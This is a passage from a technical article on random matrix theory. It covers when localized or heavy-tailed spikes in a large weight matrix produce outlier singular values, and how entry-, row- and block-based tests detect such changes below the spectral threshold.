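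Capitaine, Donati-Martin and Féral (2009), in *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues of deformations of Wigner matrices*, showed that in a symmetric matrix, the outlier from a spike whose size no other spike shares fluctuates as it would in normal noise if and only if the largest coordinate of the spike's unit vector tends to zero. If a few coordinates stay large and the rest become small, the fluctuation combines a normal variable with the noise entries whose row and column both correspond to large coordinates. Their method requires the spike to occupy far fewer than √N coordinates, which is 64 for N = 4,096, so the uniform spike needs the separate proof.

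A finite block falls between these cases. For an evenly raised 10 by 10 block, $u^\top X v$ is the sum of 100 noise entries divided by 10. This is close to normal if the noise has light tails, although a block of fixed size strictly counts as non-normal under the criterion.

In a rectangular matrix, unlike a symmetric one, one of u and v can be localized and the other delocalized, as when a change is spread across a single row. Bao and colleagues found that the fluctuations of the singular vector overlaps in this setting are normal if either u or v is delocalized, and generally non-normal only if both are localized and the noise is not normal. For a row, $u^\top X v$ is a weighted sum of all the noise in that row, so no single entry dominates. The variance of the overlap can still depend on the skewness of the noise and on how heavy its tails are.

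When a single entry is changed, the noise at that position is multiplied in the overlap by a factor equal in size to the slope of the overlap formula. In the outlier, the same noise is multiplied by the slope of the location formula. Capitaine and Donati-Martin (2018) obtained the corresponding result for complex Hermitian matrices, the complex counterpart of symmetric ones, in *Non universality of fluctuations of outlier eigenvectors for block diagonal deformations*. Their result also holds when the fixed part of the matrix has many other non-zero diagonal entries.

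The scatter for an outlier row therefore depends on how its excess squared norm is distributed. The overlap fluctuates normally if the excess is spread along the row, but if most of it is in one weight, the row behaves like a single changed entry.

### Two changes of similar size

Random scatter also limits how well the singular vectors can separate two changes. Ding's error bounds require the sizes of two spikes to differ by more than roughly σ/√δ in a square matrix, where δ is their relative excess over the threshold. That is about 3σ at 10 per cent above the threshold and σ at twice the threshold. If the spikes are closer in size, both outliers can still be visible, but each singular vector may have large coordinates at both changed positions.

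Two changes of equal size usually still produce two distinct outliers. For two diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix, the later theorem of Capitaine and colleagues gives the displacements of the outliers as the eigenvalues of a 2 by 2 random matrix, multiplied by the same slope as before. This matrix, whose two eigenvalues rarely coincide, combines independent normal variables with the noise in the four entries where the rows and columns of the changed entries cross.

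*Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (Shmalo, 2026) treats matrices in which the number of spikes grows with the dimension. Some spikes must then be closer together in size than the error of the approximation, so the theorems describe the subspace spanned by a group of singular vectors instead of each vector separately. One setting it covers is noise with independent entries and spikes in fixed directions, which is the setting relevant to changed weights. When several outliers lie close together, it is therefore safer to sum a row's squared coordinates over all their singular vectors than to look for the row in any one of them.

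## When the noise itself contains very large entries

An entry above the spectral threshold produces an outlier singular value whether someone planted it or the noise happened to contain it. Normal noise practically never contains one. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix its largest entry is near 5.6σ, and the threshold is 82σ. Heavy-tailed noise is different. Suppose that large entries become rarer only as a power of their size:

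$$P(|X_{ij}| > x) \approx C\left(\frac{\sigma}{x}\right)^{\mu}.$$

Here μ is the tail exponent, which must exceed 2 for σ to be finite, and C is the tail amplitude. The largest of nm such entries is of order σ(nm)^{1/μ}, while the threshold is σ(nm)^{1/4}. As the matrix grows, the ratio of the largest entry to the threshold therefore shrinks toward zero if μ is above 4 and grows without bound if μ is below 4.

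The expected number of noise entries above the threshold is C(nm)^{1−μ/4}. The table gives this number for the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix when the noise follows Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped and has a tail exponent equal to its number of degrees of freedom.

| Tail exponent | Median size of the largest entry | Expected number above 82σ | Chance of at least one | Singular value from an entry of the median size (edge at 169σ) |
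|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 302σ | 35 | nearly 100% | 327σ |
| 4 | 99σ | 1.5 | 78% | 172σ |
| 5 | 51σ | 0.065 | 6% | no outlier |
| 6 | 33σ | 0.003 | 0.3% | no outlier |

An exponent of 4 is also where the fourth moment, the average fourth power of an entry, becomes infinite. The connection is easy to see without assuming a power law. The expected number of entries above t times the threshold is nm times P(|X| > x), with x = tσ(nm)^{1/4}. Since nm equals (x/tσ)⁴, this number is

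$$\frac{x^4\,P(|X| > x)}{(t\sigma)^4}.$$

It tends to zero for every t exactly when x⁴P(|X| > x) tends to zero, and a finite fourth moment guarantees that.

The boundary is exact only in the limit of large matrices, and the approach to that limit is slow. For μ = 5, the expected number of entries above the threshold falls as (nm)^{−1/4}, so halving that number takes four times as many rows and four times as many columns. In a 100 by 100 matrix of the same t-distributed noise, the chance of at least one such entry is 39 per cent. Even at 4,096 by 11,008, these entries would raise the false-alarm rate of a test on the largest singular value from a nominal 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

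### Three regimes

Biroli and colleagues combined these counts with their formula for one perturbed entry to work out what happens on each side of the boundary for symmetric N by N matrices. Let S be the largest absolute value of any entry, divided by the threshold σ√N. In these units the bulk edge is at 2.

For μ above 4, the chance that |S| exceeds 1 tends to zero as N grows, and the largest eigenvalue follows the Tracy-Widom law in the limit. In a finite matrix |S| sometimes does exceed 1, and the largest eigenvalue is then |S| + 1/|S|. The eigenvalue's distribution therefore has a Tracy-Widom body with a power-law tail of exponent μ, and the tail fades slowly as N grows.

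At μ = 4, the number of entries above the threshold stays of order one as the matrix grows. The limiting distribution of the largest eigenvalue is therefore a mixture: with some fixed probability no entry exceeds the threshold and the eigenvalue is at the edge, and otherwise it is |S| + 1/|S|. This probability depends on the tail amplitude, so it can differ between two kinds of noise with the same variance and exponent. For a rectangular matrix, the probability of an outlier in pure noise is 1 − e^{−C}. With t-distributed noise C is 1.5, which gives the 78 per cent in the table at any matrix size.

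For μ between 2 and 4, the number of entries above the threshold grows with N, and nearly every one produces its own outlier because the large entries rarely share a row or a column. The share of rows containing two of them falls as N^{2−μ}. In the example with μ = 3, roughly one matrix in five would have a pair of its 35 large entries in the same row or column. The bulk keeps its usual shape because the outliers are a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues. Since |S| grows without limit, the correction 1/|S| becomes negligible, and the top eigenvalues approach the largest entries. This convergence also requires very large matrices, because at μ = 3 the ratio of the largest entry to the threshold grows only as (nm)^{1/12}. In the table, the singular value is still 8 per cent larger than the entry that causes it.

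### The simulations

Biroli and colleagues pointed out a gap in their own argument for μ above 4. They first removed every entry larger than a fixed multiple of σ, which leaves noise with all moments finite and a Tracy-Widom largest eigenvalue. They then put the removed entries back. A theorem by Péché justifies this step if the removed entries form a matrix whose rank is a vanishing fraction of N and whose largest eigenvalue is below the threshold. But the number of removed entries is a small fraction of N², far more than the theorem covers. They conjectured that the result still holds because the entries are scattered at random, and tested the conjecture numerically.

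They simulated matrices with μ = 5 and N = 200, 500 and 1,000, and kept only those whose largest entry was below 95 per cent of the threshold. After rescaling by the expected power of N, the three histograms of the largest eigenvalue overlapped and matched the Tracy-Widom curve. They had centred the data and set the curve's variance to match N = 500, so the agreement supports the distribution's shape and its scaling with N, but not its absolute width. Other values of μ gave similar agreement.

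Without the selection, at least one entry exceeded the threshold with probability 75.2 per cent at N = 1,000, and the largest eigenvalue had a marked power-law tail. Pure noise therefore produced an outlier more often than not, even in a matrix of a million entries with a finite fourth moment. The 75.2 per cent figure depends on the tail amplitude of the simulated noise as well as on the exponent. It corresponds to an average of about 1.4 entries above the threshold per matrix, whereas t-distributed noise with five degrees of freedom would exceed the threshold in only 8 per cent of symmetric matrices of that size.

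The simulations for μ = 4 used matrices of size 1,000 and 2,000. The predicted curve for the largest eigenvalue matched the histogram, and this was a stricter test because the tail amplitude was taken from the simulated entries instead of fitted. The prediction also includes a spike at exactly 2, from matrices with no entry above the threshold, but the simulations could not separate this spike from the rest of the histogram. Because |S| + 1/|S| hardly changes when |S| is near 1, many matrices with an entry slightly above the threshold also have a largest eigenvalue very close to 2.

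Scatter plots separated them better. Plotted against |S|, the largest eigenvalue stayed near 2 up to |S| = 1 and then followed |S| + 1/|S|. A second plot showed how concentrated the top eigenvector was, measured by the sum of the fourth powers of its coordinates. This sum is close to zero for a vector spread over thousands of coordinates and ½ for a vector split equally between two. The simulated eigenvectors followed the predicted value of ½(1 − 1/S²)², which is zero at the threshold |S| = 1 and 0.28 at |S| = 2.

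### Which parts are now theorems

Mathematicians have since proved the results for all three regimes in both rectangular and symmetric matrices. Soshnikov had already proved the result for symmetric matrices with exponents below 2 in *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues of Wigner Random Matrices*. In that case, the largest eigenvalues, divided by the typical size of the largest entry, behave like the largest values in a list of independent heavy-tailed numbers.

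Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007), in *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, extended this to every exponent μ below 4 and to rectangular matrices whose sides grow in proportion. The lower bound holds because each entry equals $e_i^\top W f_j$, so the largest singular value is at least as large as any entry. For the upper bound, Soshnikov used the fact that the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed the largest row sum of absolute values. With μ below 2, one huge entry dominates its row and this bound is tight. With μ above 2 it is too loose, since thousands of ordinary entries of size σ add up to more than the largest one. Auffinger and colleagues therefore separated the entries by size and bounded the contribution of the smaller ones using traces of high powers of the matrix.

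Benaych-Georges and Péché (2012), in *Localization and delocalization for heavy tailed band matrices*, proved that below the boundary each top eigenvector of a symmetric matrix concentrates on the row and column numbers of one large entry. They also showed that the boundary moves when most of the matrix is empty. If each row of an N by N matrix has about N^β noisy entries, the largest entry is of order N^{(1+β)/μ} and the bulk edge of order N^{β/2}, so they meet at

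$$\mu = 2\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

For a full matrix, the boundary is 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 64 noisy entries per row, β is ½ and the boundary is 6. Reducing the number of noisy entries per row lowers the bulk edge faster than it lowers the largest entry, so the noise must have lighter tails to avoid producing outliers.

Above the boundary, Lee and Yin settled the conjecture for symmetric matrices by proving that the Tracy-Widom law holds if and only if x⁴P(|X| > x) tends to zero, which is the condition from the counting argument. Ding and Yang proved the same equivalence for rectangular matrices. This condition is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. For example, if P(|X| > x) falls as 1/(x⁴ log x), the fourth moment is infinite but the Tracy-Widom law still holds.

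Auffinger and colleagues left the boundary case open. Diaconu proved the mixture for symmetric matrices in an earlier paper, assuming noise symmetric about zero with x⁴P(|X| > x) tending to a positive constant. Han (2024), in *Deformed Fréchet law for Wigner and sample covariance matrices*, gave a different proof that also covers rectangular matrices. This proof makes the picture of Biroli and colleagues rigorous by splitting the noise into two parts that are independent once the positions of the large entries are known. The first part contains only entries well below the threshold, and a recent theorem by Brailovskaya and van Handel shows that it responds to a fixed low-rank change just as normal noise does. The second part contains the large entries. With high probability, only a few of them matter and no two share a row or column, so each acts as a separate spike.

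Han gives the location of the outlier in a rectangular matrix as the root of an equation described as hard to solve explicitly. That equation is the determinant condition for a single changed entry, written in different units, so the location formula for that case gives an explicit solution. For symmetric matrices, Han also proved that the top eigenvector has the predicted overlap, 1 − 1/S², with a vector that is nonzero only on two coordinates. Han expects the method to extend to rectangular matrices, but that calculation remains to be done.

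These results all concern singular values, or eigenvalues of symmetric matrices. The eigenvalues of a non-symmetric square matrix are much less sensitive to large entries. For example, a matrix whose only non-zero entry is off the diagonal has a singular value equal to that entry's size, but all its eigenvalues are zero. For a large class of low-rank changes, *Finite rank perturbation of non-Hermitian random matrices* (2024) finds that the expected outlier eigenvalues appear even when the noise entries have only a finite variance.

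### Spikes planted in heavy-tailed noise

If the noise already produces outliers, a planted spike has to compete with them. Diaconu studied this for a spike θvvᵀ added to symmetric heavy-tailed noise. Below exponent 4 the result is simple. Let b be the size that noise entries exceed once per matrix on average. For a spike of size tb, with t fixed, the largest eigenvalue divided by b converges to the larger of t and a random number E, where

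$$P(E < x) = \exp(-x^{-\mu}).$$

E is the limit of the largest noise entry divided by b. The direction v does not matter, so a spike on one entry and a spike spread over the whole matrix give the same limit. The top eigenvector of the noise is concentrated on two coordinates, and v is almost certain to be small at both. The spike and the largest entry therefore act separately, and the largest eigenvalue is determined by whichever is bigger.

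The theorem is for symmetric matrices, but for one planted entry in a rectangular matrix the comparison is only between that entry and the largest noise entry. With t-distributed noise and μ = 3, b is 267σ in the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix. A planted entry has a 37 per cent chance of being the largest in the matrix at that size and a 95 per cent chance at 720σ. In normal noise, 92σ was enough for reliable detection. In the heavy-tailed noise, a planted entry of 100σ still produces an outlier, but on average 19 noise entries are larger and produce larger outliers.

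At exponent 4 the spike and the threshold are of the same order, and Diaconu treats localized and delocalized spikes separately. In units where the threshold for normal noise is 1, when a spike of size θ sits on a few coordinates, the largest eigenvalue converges to the larger of f(θ) and f(S), where f(x) is x + 1/x above 1 and 2 below it. The threshold for the spike is therefore still 1. For a delocalized spike, Diaconu replaces f(θ) with a function F(θ), defined as the growth rate of a sum over walks, and bounds it from above and below. The bounds show that F equals 2 up to θ = 1 and exceeds 2 beyond θ = 128/89, about 1.44. The delocalized threshold is therefore known only to lie between these two values, or between 64σ and 92σ in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

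The sum can in fact be evaluated exactly. It counts closed walks of length 2p that combine steps along the spike, each with weight θ, and excursions through the noise, which the Catalan numbers count. Write s(θ, p) for the sum, so that F² is the growth rate of s in p. Let c be the generating function of the Catalan numbers in the variable x², which satisfies c = 1 + x²c². Adding up all the ways to place the excursions between the spike steps gives

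$$\sum_p s(\theta, p)\,x^{2p} = \frac{c-1}{c}\cdot\frac{(\theta x c)^2}{1 - (\theta x c)^2}.$$

The growth rate depends on the smallest positive x at which this expression has a singularity. For θ above 1, the singularity is where θxc = 1. Substituting xc = 1/θ into the equation for c gives c = 1 + 1/θ², so 1/x = θ + 1/θ. For θ up to 1, the singularity is at x = ½, where the square root in c vanishes. So F(θ) is θ + 1/θ above 1 and 2 below it, the same as f(θ), and the delocalized threshold is also 1.

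Splitting the noise as Han does gives the same answer. Brailovskaya and van Handel's theorem allows any fixed low-rank matrix, so that matrix can include both the planted spike and the few largest noise entries. A delocalized spike is nearly perpendicular to all of those entries.

In *BBP Transition for Deformed Inhomogeneous Random Matrices*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) prove that when large noise entries are rare enough, the usual threshold and outlier location hold for symmetric matrices and any fixed spike direction, localized or not. If the entries have equal variances, their fourth powers need only be uniformly integrable, which for identically distributed entries means a finite fourth moment. Uneven noise requires more moments. When each row has N^β noisy entries of equal variance, the number required is 2(1 + 1/β), which agrees with the boundary that Benaych-Georges and Péché found.

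Below the boundary, a spread-out spike well above the usual threshold can leave no trace in the top eigenvector. Ding, Hopkins and Steurer (2020), in *Estimating Rank-One Spikes from Heavy-Tailed Noise via Self-Avoiding Walks*, showed how to recover part of the spike's direction from the matrix whenever the spike is above the threshold for normal noise. Computing the top eigenvector amounts to raising the matrix to a high power, which sums products of entries along all walks. A walk that goes back and forth over one huge entry contributes a high power of that entry, which outweighs the other terms. Their method sums only over walks that never visit the same row number twice, so each entry appears at most once in a product and the analysis needs only a finite variance. The method requires the spike's largest coordinate to shrink as the matrix grows, so it does not apply to a single changed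 entry.

### What an outlier on one entry shows

The spectrum can't be used to tell whether a single large entry is a planted change or noise. In both cases, the outlier depends on the entry's size, and the outlier's singular vectors depend on the entry's position. An outlier that comes from one entry is overwhelming evidence against light-tailed noise, but it does not by itself show that training put useful information there.

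Biroli and colleagues give a financial example of the same problem. It has 500 independent series of returns with 1,000 observations each (Q = 2 in their notation) and a tail exponent of 3, which they consider reasonable for intraday price changes. The largest of the 500,000 returns is around 79 standard deviations, and the threshold is 26.6. Their formula gives a largest eigenvalue of about 8 for the covariance matrix, compared with a Marchenko-Pastur edge of 2.914. An analyst who relied on the edge would wrongly conclude that some of the series move together, when the eigenvalue comes from one extreme return in one series.

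The other entries of the matrix are more informative than the spectrum about whether a very large entry is part of the noise. Noise with a power-law tail has many moderately large entries for each very large one. With μ = 3, a matrix with 35 entries above 82σ should have about 280 above 41σ. The largest entries follow Poisson statistics, so the largest is more than r times the second largest with probability r^{−μ}. For μ = 3 and r = 2 this is one in eight, so a factor of two is little evidence against noise. But if one weight is at 100σ and the next largest is at 5.6σ, the probability is below one in 5,000, and heavy-tailed noise with the same distribution everywhere becomes a poor explanation too. Shuffling the entries cannot show whether the large entry is part of the noise, because it moves the entry without changing its size.

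Even a clear gap shows only that the weight has a different origin from the others. If the initial weights were drawn from a normal distribution, a weight of 100σ must have grown during training, but it may not help the model. Testing whether it does requires an experiment on the network itself, such as setting the weight to zero and measuring how much worse the model performs.

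## Tests that find localized changes below the spectral threshold

In a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix of normal noise with standard deviation σ, a single changed weight must reach about 92σ to show up reliably in the largest singular value. A test based on the largest entry detects it at 8σ. Between 8σ and the spectral threshold of 82σ, the weight is obvious in a histogram of the entries but produces no outlier singular value. Changed rows and small blocks have similar gaps between the size that a targeted test can detect and the spectral threshold.

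### The largest entry

For large x, a normal noise entry exceeds xσ in absolute value with probability close to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,e^{-x^2/2}/x$. Among nm entries, the expected number beyond xσ is therefore

$$nm\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{x}.$$

The exponential cancels the factor nm when x = √(2 log nm), which is 5.94 in the example. This leaves 1/√(π log nm), or 0.13, so a cutoff at 5.94σ gives a false alarm in about 12 per cent of pure noise matrices. The false-alarm rate falls to 1 per cent with a cutoff at 6.35σ and to one in a million at 7.6σ.

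A weight whose observed size is above 6.35σ passes the 1 per cent test by definition. A change added to an unknown noise value must exceed that threshold by 1.64σ, for a total of about 8σ, to pass 95 per cent of the time.

### Row and column lengths

The squared length of a noise row is σ² times the sum of m squared standard normal numbers. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the standard deviation of the squared length is a fraction √(2/m) of its average, or 1.35 per cent for a row of 11,008 entries. The longest of n rows typically lies within √(2 log n) standard deviations of the average. For 4,096 rows that is 4.1 standard deviations, or 5.5 per cent. A cutoff 6.3 per cent above the average has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, whereas a row shows up in the singular values only when its excess reaches 61 per cent. For columns, the cutoff is 11 per cent and the spectral threshold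 is 164 per cent.

The longest-row test can detect a spike once θ² reaches about 2σ²√(m log n), while the spike shows up in the singular values only above θ² = σ²√(nm). The spectral threshold is higher by a factor of √n/(2√(log n)), which is 11 in the example and grows with n.

If every entry in the row shifts by the same amount d, the row's sum is a better statistic than its Euclidean length. Dividing the sum by √m gives a normally distributed value with standard deviation σ, and the shift moves its mean by d√m, which is θ. The table compares these tests at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 95 per cent.

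| Change | Direct test | θ needed by the direct test | θ needed by the largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | Largest entry | 8.0σ | 92σ |
| One row, any pattern | Longest row | 31σ | 92σ |
| One column, any pattern | Longest column | 25σ | 92σ |
| One row, equal shifts | Largest row sum | 6.4σ | 92σ |

In the last case, each entry moves by only 0.06σ. No histogram of the whole matrix would reveal such a shift.

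### Blocks of unknown position

Suppose every entry in a block of k rows and l columns increases by d, and nobody knows which rows and columns. The size of this spike is θ = d√(kl). Butucea and Ingster (2013) analyse two tests for this problem in *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix*.

The sum test adds up all the entries of the matrix. The noise in this total has standard deviation σ√(nm) and the block shifts it by dkl, so the test becomes reliable when

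$$\frac{d\,kl}{\sigma\sqrt{nm}} \to \infty.$$

The scan test adds up the entries of every possible k by l block and takes the largest total. Divided by √(kl), the total of the right block is shifted by θ and has noise of standard deviation σ. The number of candidate blocks is $\binom{n}{k}\binom{m}{l}$. By the argument used for the largest entry, the best block in pure noise reaches about σ times the square root of twice the logarithm of that number. When the block is a small part of the matrix, the scan therefore succeeds if θ² exceeds

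$$2\sigma^2\left(k\log\frac{n}{k} + l\log\frac{m}{l}\right)$$

by a fixed proportion.

Butucea and Ingster prove that, in the limit, no test does better than running both. If the shift is too small for either test to detect, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to nearly one, as they would for guessing. For this lower bound, they assume that both sides of the block grow while becoming a vanishing fraction of the matrix, and that the two terms in the scan condition are of similar size.

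The next table gives the shift d needed to detect a square block in the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, again with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 95 per cent.

| Block | Largest entry | Scan | Sum | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 8.0σ | 8.0σ | 27,000σ | 92σ |
| 10 by 10 | 4.5σ | 1.9σ | 270σ | 9.2σ |
| 100 by 100 | 2.9σ | 0.47σ | 2.7σ | 0.92σ |
| 300 by 300 | 2.4σ | 0.24σ | 0.30σ | 0.31σ |
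| 1,000 by 1,000 | 1.8σ | 0.11σ | 0.027σ | 0.092σ |

The scan is the best test for blocks up to about 350 by 350, and the sum is best for larger ones. The scan column is calculated as if the candidate blocks never overlapped, so the true requirement is somewhat lower, especially for the largest blocks. If the scan takes too long to compute, the largest entry is best for blocks up to about 25 by 25, the largest singular value from there to about 290 by 290, and the sum for anything larger.

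Computing the scan exactly is infeasible even for small blocks, because the example matrix contains about 10⁶³ blocks of size 10 by 10. Butucea and Ingster used a heuristic search in their simulations. The search starts from k random rows, picks the l columns with the largest sums over those rows, then picks the k rows with the largest sums over those columns, and repeats until the block's sum stops rising. They restarted it 10,000 times for each matrix.

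In 200 by 200 matrices, the limiting formula predicts a critical shift of 1.72σ for a 5 by 5 block and 1.19σ for a 10 by 10 block, below the spectral thresholds of 2.83σ and 1.41σ. The simulated tests missed about half the blocks with shifts near the critical values and very few with shifts slightly above them.

### Mixed signs and scattered entries

When the signs of the shifts vary inside the block, sums cancel. Butucea and Ingster then replace each entry by its square minus σ² and scan those values instead. The critical size becomes

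$$\theta^2 = 2\sigma^2\sqrt{kl\left(k\log\frac{n}{k} + l\log\frac{m}{l}\right)}.$$

For a 100 by 100 block with random signs, this gives shifts of 0.76σ. If each entry shifts by d, the block's largest singular value is only about 20d, so the shifts would have to be about 4σ to show up in the spectrum.

Scattered changes are the hardest to detect from the spectrum, because each one must exceed 82σ on its own. A statistic called higher criticism can detect much smaller ones. For each cutoff, it compares the number of entries above the cutoff with the number expected from noise, measured in standard deviations, and it takes the largest discrepancy. For 100 scattered entries in the example, the limiting formula that Butucea and Ingster quote puts the critical shift at 2.9σ. A real matrix of this size would need a somewhat larger shift, since at 2.9σ the discrepancy involves only a few entries.

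If the block is known to consist of neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns, there are far fewer places to search, and the critical shift for a 10 by 10 block falls to about 0.5σ. This is useful for images, but less so for weight matrices, where the order of the rows is often arbitrary.

### What a fast test can achieve

Ma and Wu (2015), in *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection*, give evidence that for many block sizes no fast algorithm can match the scan, which tries every block. Their evidence depends on the planted clique problem, which is to decide whether all the pairs within some hidden group of vertices have been joined in a random graph on N vertices, where each pair is otherwise joined with probability one half. This is possible in principle once the group is somewhat larger than 2 log₂ N. But despite decades of work, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for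 groups much smaller than √N, and many computer scientists assume that none exists.

Ma and Wu show how to turn any fast block test into a fast clique test. They take the part of the graph's adjacency matrix that links one half of the vertices to the other, and replace each entry with a random number whose distribution depends on whether the pair is joined. They choose the two distributions so that a pair outside the clique, which is joined at random, gives nearly standard normal noise, while a pair inside the clique gives a normal number with a raised mean. They then cut the matrix into tiles, add the tiles and rescale the sum. The result is almost exactly a noise matrix, with a raised block if the graph contained a clique.

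(A normal random number has infinitely many digits, which makes computing time hard to define. Ma and Wu therefore round the entries, to 48 binary places for a matrix with 4,096 rows, and prove that this does not make the problem noticeably easier or harder.)

For a k by k block in an n by n matrix, the sum test succeeds if dk²/(σn) grows without limit, and the largest-entry test succeeds if d stays above 2σ√(log n) by a fixed proportion. Both tests read each entry only once. If the planted clique assumption is true, no polynomial-time test has two error rates that sum to less than 2/3 when d is below σ/(6√(log n)) and smaller than σn/k² by some power of k. When k is smaller than n^{2/3} by a power of n, the smallest d that any test can detect is below what fast tests can reach. When k is above n^{2/3}, the sum test is optimal up to a constant. For a square matrix with as many entries as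 the example, n^{2/3} is about 356, close to where the table switches from the scan test to the sum test.

A logarithmic gap remains between what the fast tests achieve and what the assumption rules out. Ma and Wu suggest that spectral methods might close part of this gap. The survey *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) presents the same limits alongside limits for finding communities in networks, which need a slightly stronger version of the assumption.

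At realistic sizes, the fast tests are only slightly less sensitive than the scan. For square blocks in the example matrix, the best of the three fast tests needs a shift at most about 3.5 times as large as the scan needs, and the ratio is largest for blocks near 25 by 25. For a single entry there is no loss in sensitivity, because the scan reduces to taking the largest entry.

Similar limits apply to sparse principal component analysis, the search for a direction of extra variance that involves only $k$ of $n$ variables. In matrix terms, $k$ rows share a random pattern across the $m$ columns. Ma and Wu report a result by Berthet and Rigollet for $k$ below $\sqrt{n}$ and $m$ no larger than $n$. With unlimited computing, a test can detect extra variance of order $\sqrt{k \log n / m}$ relative to the noise, but under the planted clique assumption, fast tests cannot detect extra variance below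 $\sqrt{k^b/m}$ for any $b$ less than 2.

The longest-row test comes close to that limit. If extra variance a is spread equally over k rows, each row's squared length grows by a fraction a/k, and the test detects this when a is about 2k√(log n / m). The change shows up in the spectrum only when a reaches √(n/m), whatever k is. With 4,096 rows, the longest-row test is therefore more sensitive than the spectrum to patterns shared by up to about 11 rows.

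### Why singular values miss these changes

Rotating normal noise doesn't change its distribution, so the distribution of the singular values depends on θ but not on the direction of the spike.

In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, the largest-entry test easily finds a spike of size 50σ on a single entry. A spike of the same size that raises every entry by 0.0074σ shifts the sum of the entries by 50 standard deviations, so the sum test finds it. If the spike's directions u and v are uniformly random, no test can find it reliably. All three spikes give the same distribution of singular values, so a test that uses only the singular values cannot do better on the first two than on the third. The largest-entry and sum tests do better because they use some knowledge of the spike's direction, and localization is one form of such knowledge.

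Montanari, Reichman and Zeitouni (2014) turned this observation into a theorem for symmetric n by n matrices of normal noise in *On the limitation of spectral methods*. Let the spike be θvvᵀ, where v is any unit vector, localized or not, and suppose that θ/(σ√n) stays below some fixed number less than 1 as n grows. They prove that if the probability of an event defined by the eigenvalues tends to zero in pure noise, it also tends to zero when the spike is present. This property, called contiguity, means that no test based on the eigenvalues alone can have both error rates tending to zero, even if it uses all of them and has unlimited computing time.

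Suppose every entry in a hidden block of L rows and the same L columns is raised by σ. No eigenvalue test can reliably detect the block if L stays below √n by a fixed proportion, but a test that searches the entries can detect it once L exceeds a constant times log n. At n = 4,096, √n is 64 and log n is 8.3.

The proof needs only one calculation, which also works for rectangular matrices. Give the spike random directions, and let Λ be the probability density of the observed matrix with the spike divided by its density without it. The average of Λ² over pure noise is

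$$E\,\Lambda^2 = E\exp\left(\frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2}\,(u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')\right),$$

where u′ and v′ are a second, independent pair of random directions. The inner product of two random unit vectors with n coordinates is close to g/√n, where g is a standard normal number. The average is then close to

$$E\exp(t\,g\,g') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-t^2}}, \qquad t = \frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{nm}},$$

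which is finite exactly when θ is below the spectral threshold. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an event with probability P in pure noise has probability at most √(P · EΛ²) with the spike. If EΛ² stays bounded, an event that becomes rare in noise must also become rare with the spike.

Montanari and colleagues do this for symmetric and asymmetric square matrices. Johnstone and Onatski (2015), in *Testing in high-dimensional spiked models*, prove contiguity below the threshold for a family of spiked models, including a fixed spike added to a rectangular matrix of normal noise.

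Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, give an inequality that turns EΛ² into a limit on the error rates. If a test has false-alarm rate A and detection rate D, then

$$\frac{D^2}{A} + \frac{(1-D)^2}{1-A} \le E\,\Lambda^2.$$

For the 50σ spike, t is 0.37 and EΛ² is about 1.08. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, no test that uses only the singular values can detect the spike more than about 3.8 per cent of the time, even if the spike is a single entry nine times the largest noise value.

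### The detection that remains

Singular values still carry a little information about a spike below the threshold. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, worked out exactly how much, for a model in which one direction has extra variance. A row with unusually strong noise is the localized case. If σ is known and the excess is t times what the spectrum needs, the best possible test based on singular values has detection rate

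$$1 - \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-A) - \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-t^2)}\right),$$

where A is the false-alarm rate and Φ is the normal distribution function. With 5 per cent false alarms, the detection rate is 10 per cent at t = 0.5, 18 per cent at t = 0.8 and 23 per cent at t = 0.9. It approaches 100 per cent as t approaches 1, but only very close to the threshold.

At t = 0.5, a row in the example has 31 per cent more squared length than expected, which is 23 standard deviations in a test of row lengths. The best singular-value test detects the same row 10 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

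Below the threshold, a spike still slightly shifts the whole set of singular values relative to the Marchenko-Pastur law. The optimal statistic of Onatski and colleagues uses this shift. It sums the logarithms of $z^2 - s_i^2$ over all the singular values, with $z^2$ taken from the location formula, even though no singular value lies at $z$. They also show that a test based on the largest singular value alone detects the spike exactly as often as it gives a false alarm.

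A simpler statistic, the sum of the squared singular values, accounts for most of the effect. It equals the sum of the squared entries, which the spike raises by θ² on average. Noise gives this sum a standard deviation of σ²√(2nm), so the spike shifts it by t/√2 standard deviations. At t = 0.5, a test based on the sum has a detection rate of 9.8 per cent, compared with 10.3 per cent for the optimal test. (Montanari and colleagues use the trace in the same way for symmetric matrices.) But this test requires a very precise value of σ. When σ is unknown, the best detection rate is 6.6 per cent according to the formula of Onatski and colleagues, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

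*Signal Detection in High Dimension* (2012) finds that, for several spikes, the same limit applies not only to tests based on singular values but to every test whose result does not change when the rows are rotated. The limit does not apply to tests based on row lengths, because rotating the rows changes those lengths.

### Sparse spikes

Perry and colleagues study how sparse a spike must be, under symmetric normal noise, before some test can detect it below the spectral threshold. If each coordinate of the spike's direction is +1/√n or −1/√n at random, no test is reliable below that threshold. If each coordinate is instead zero with probability 1 − ρ, and the nonzero coordinates have equal size and random signs, the spectral threshold is optimal for only some values of ρ.

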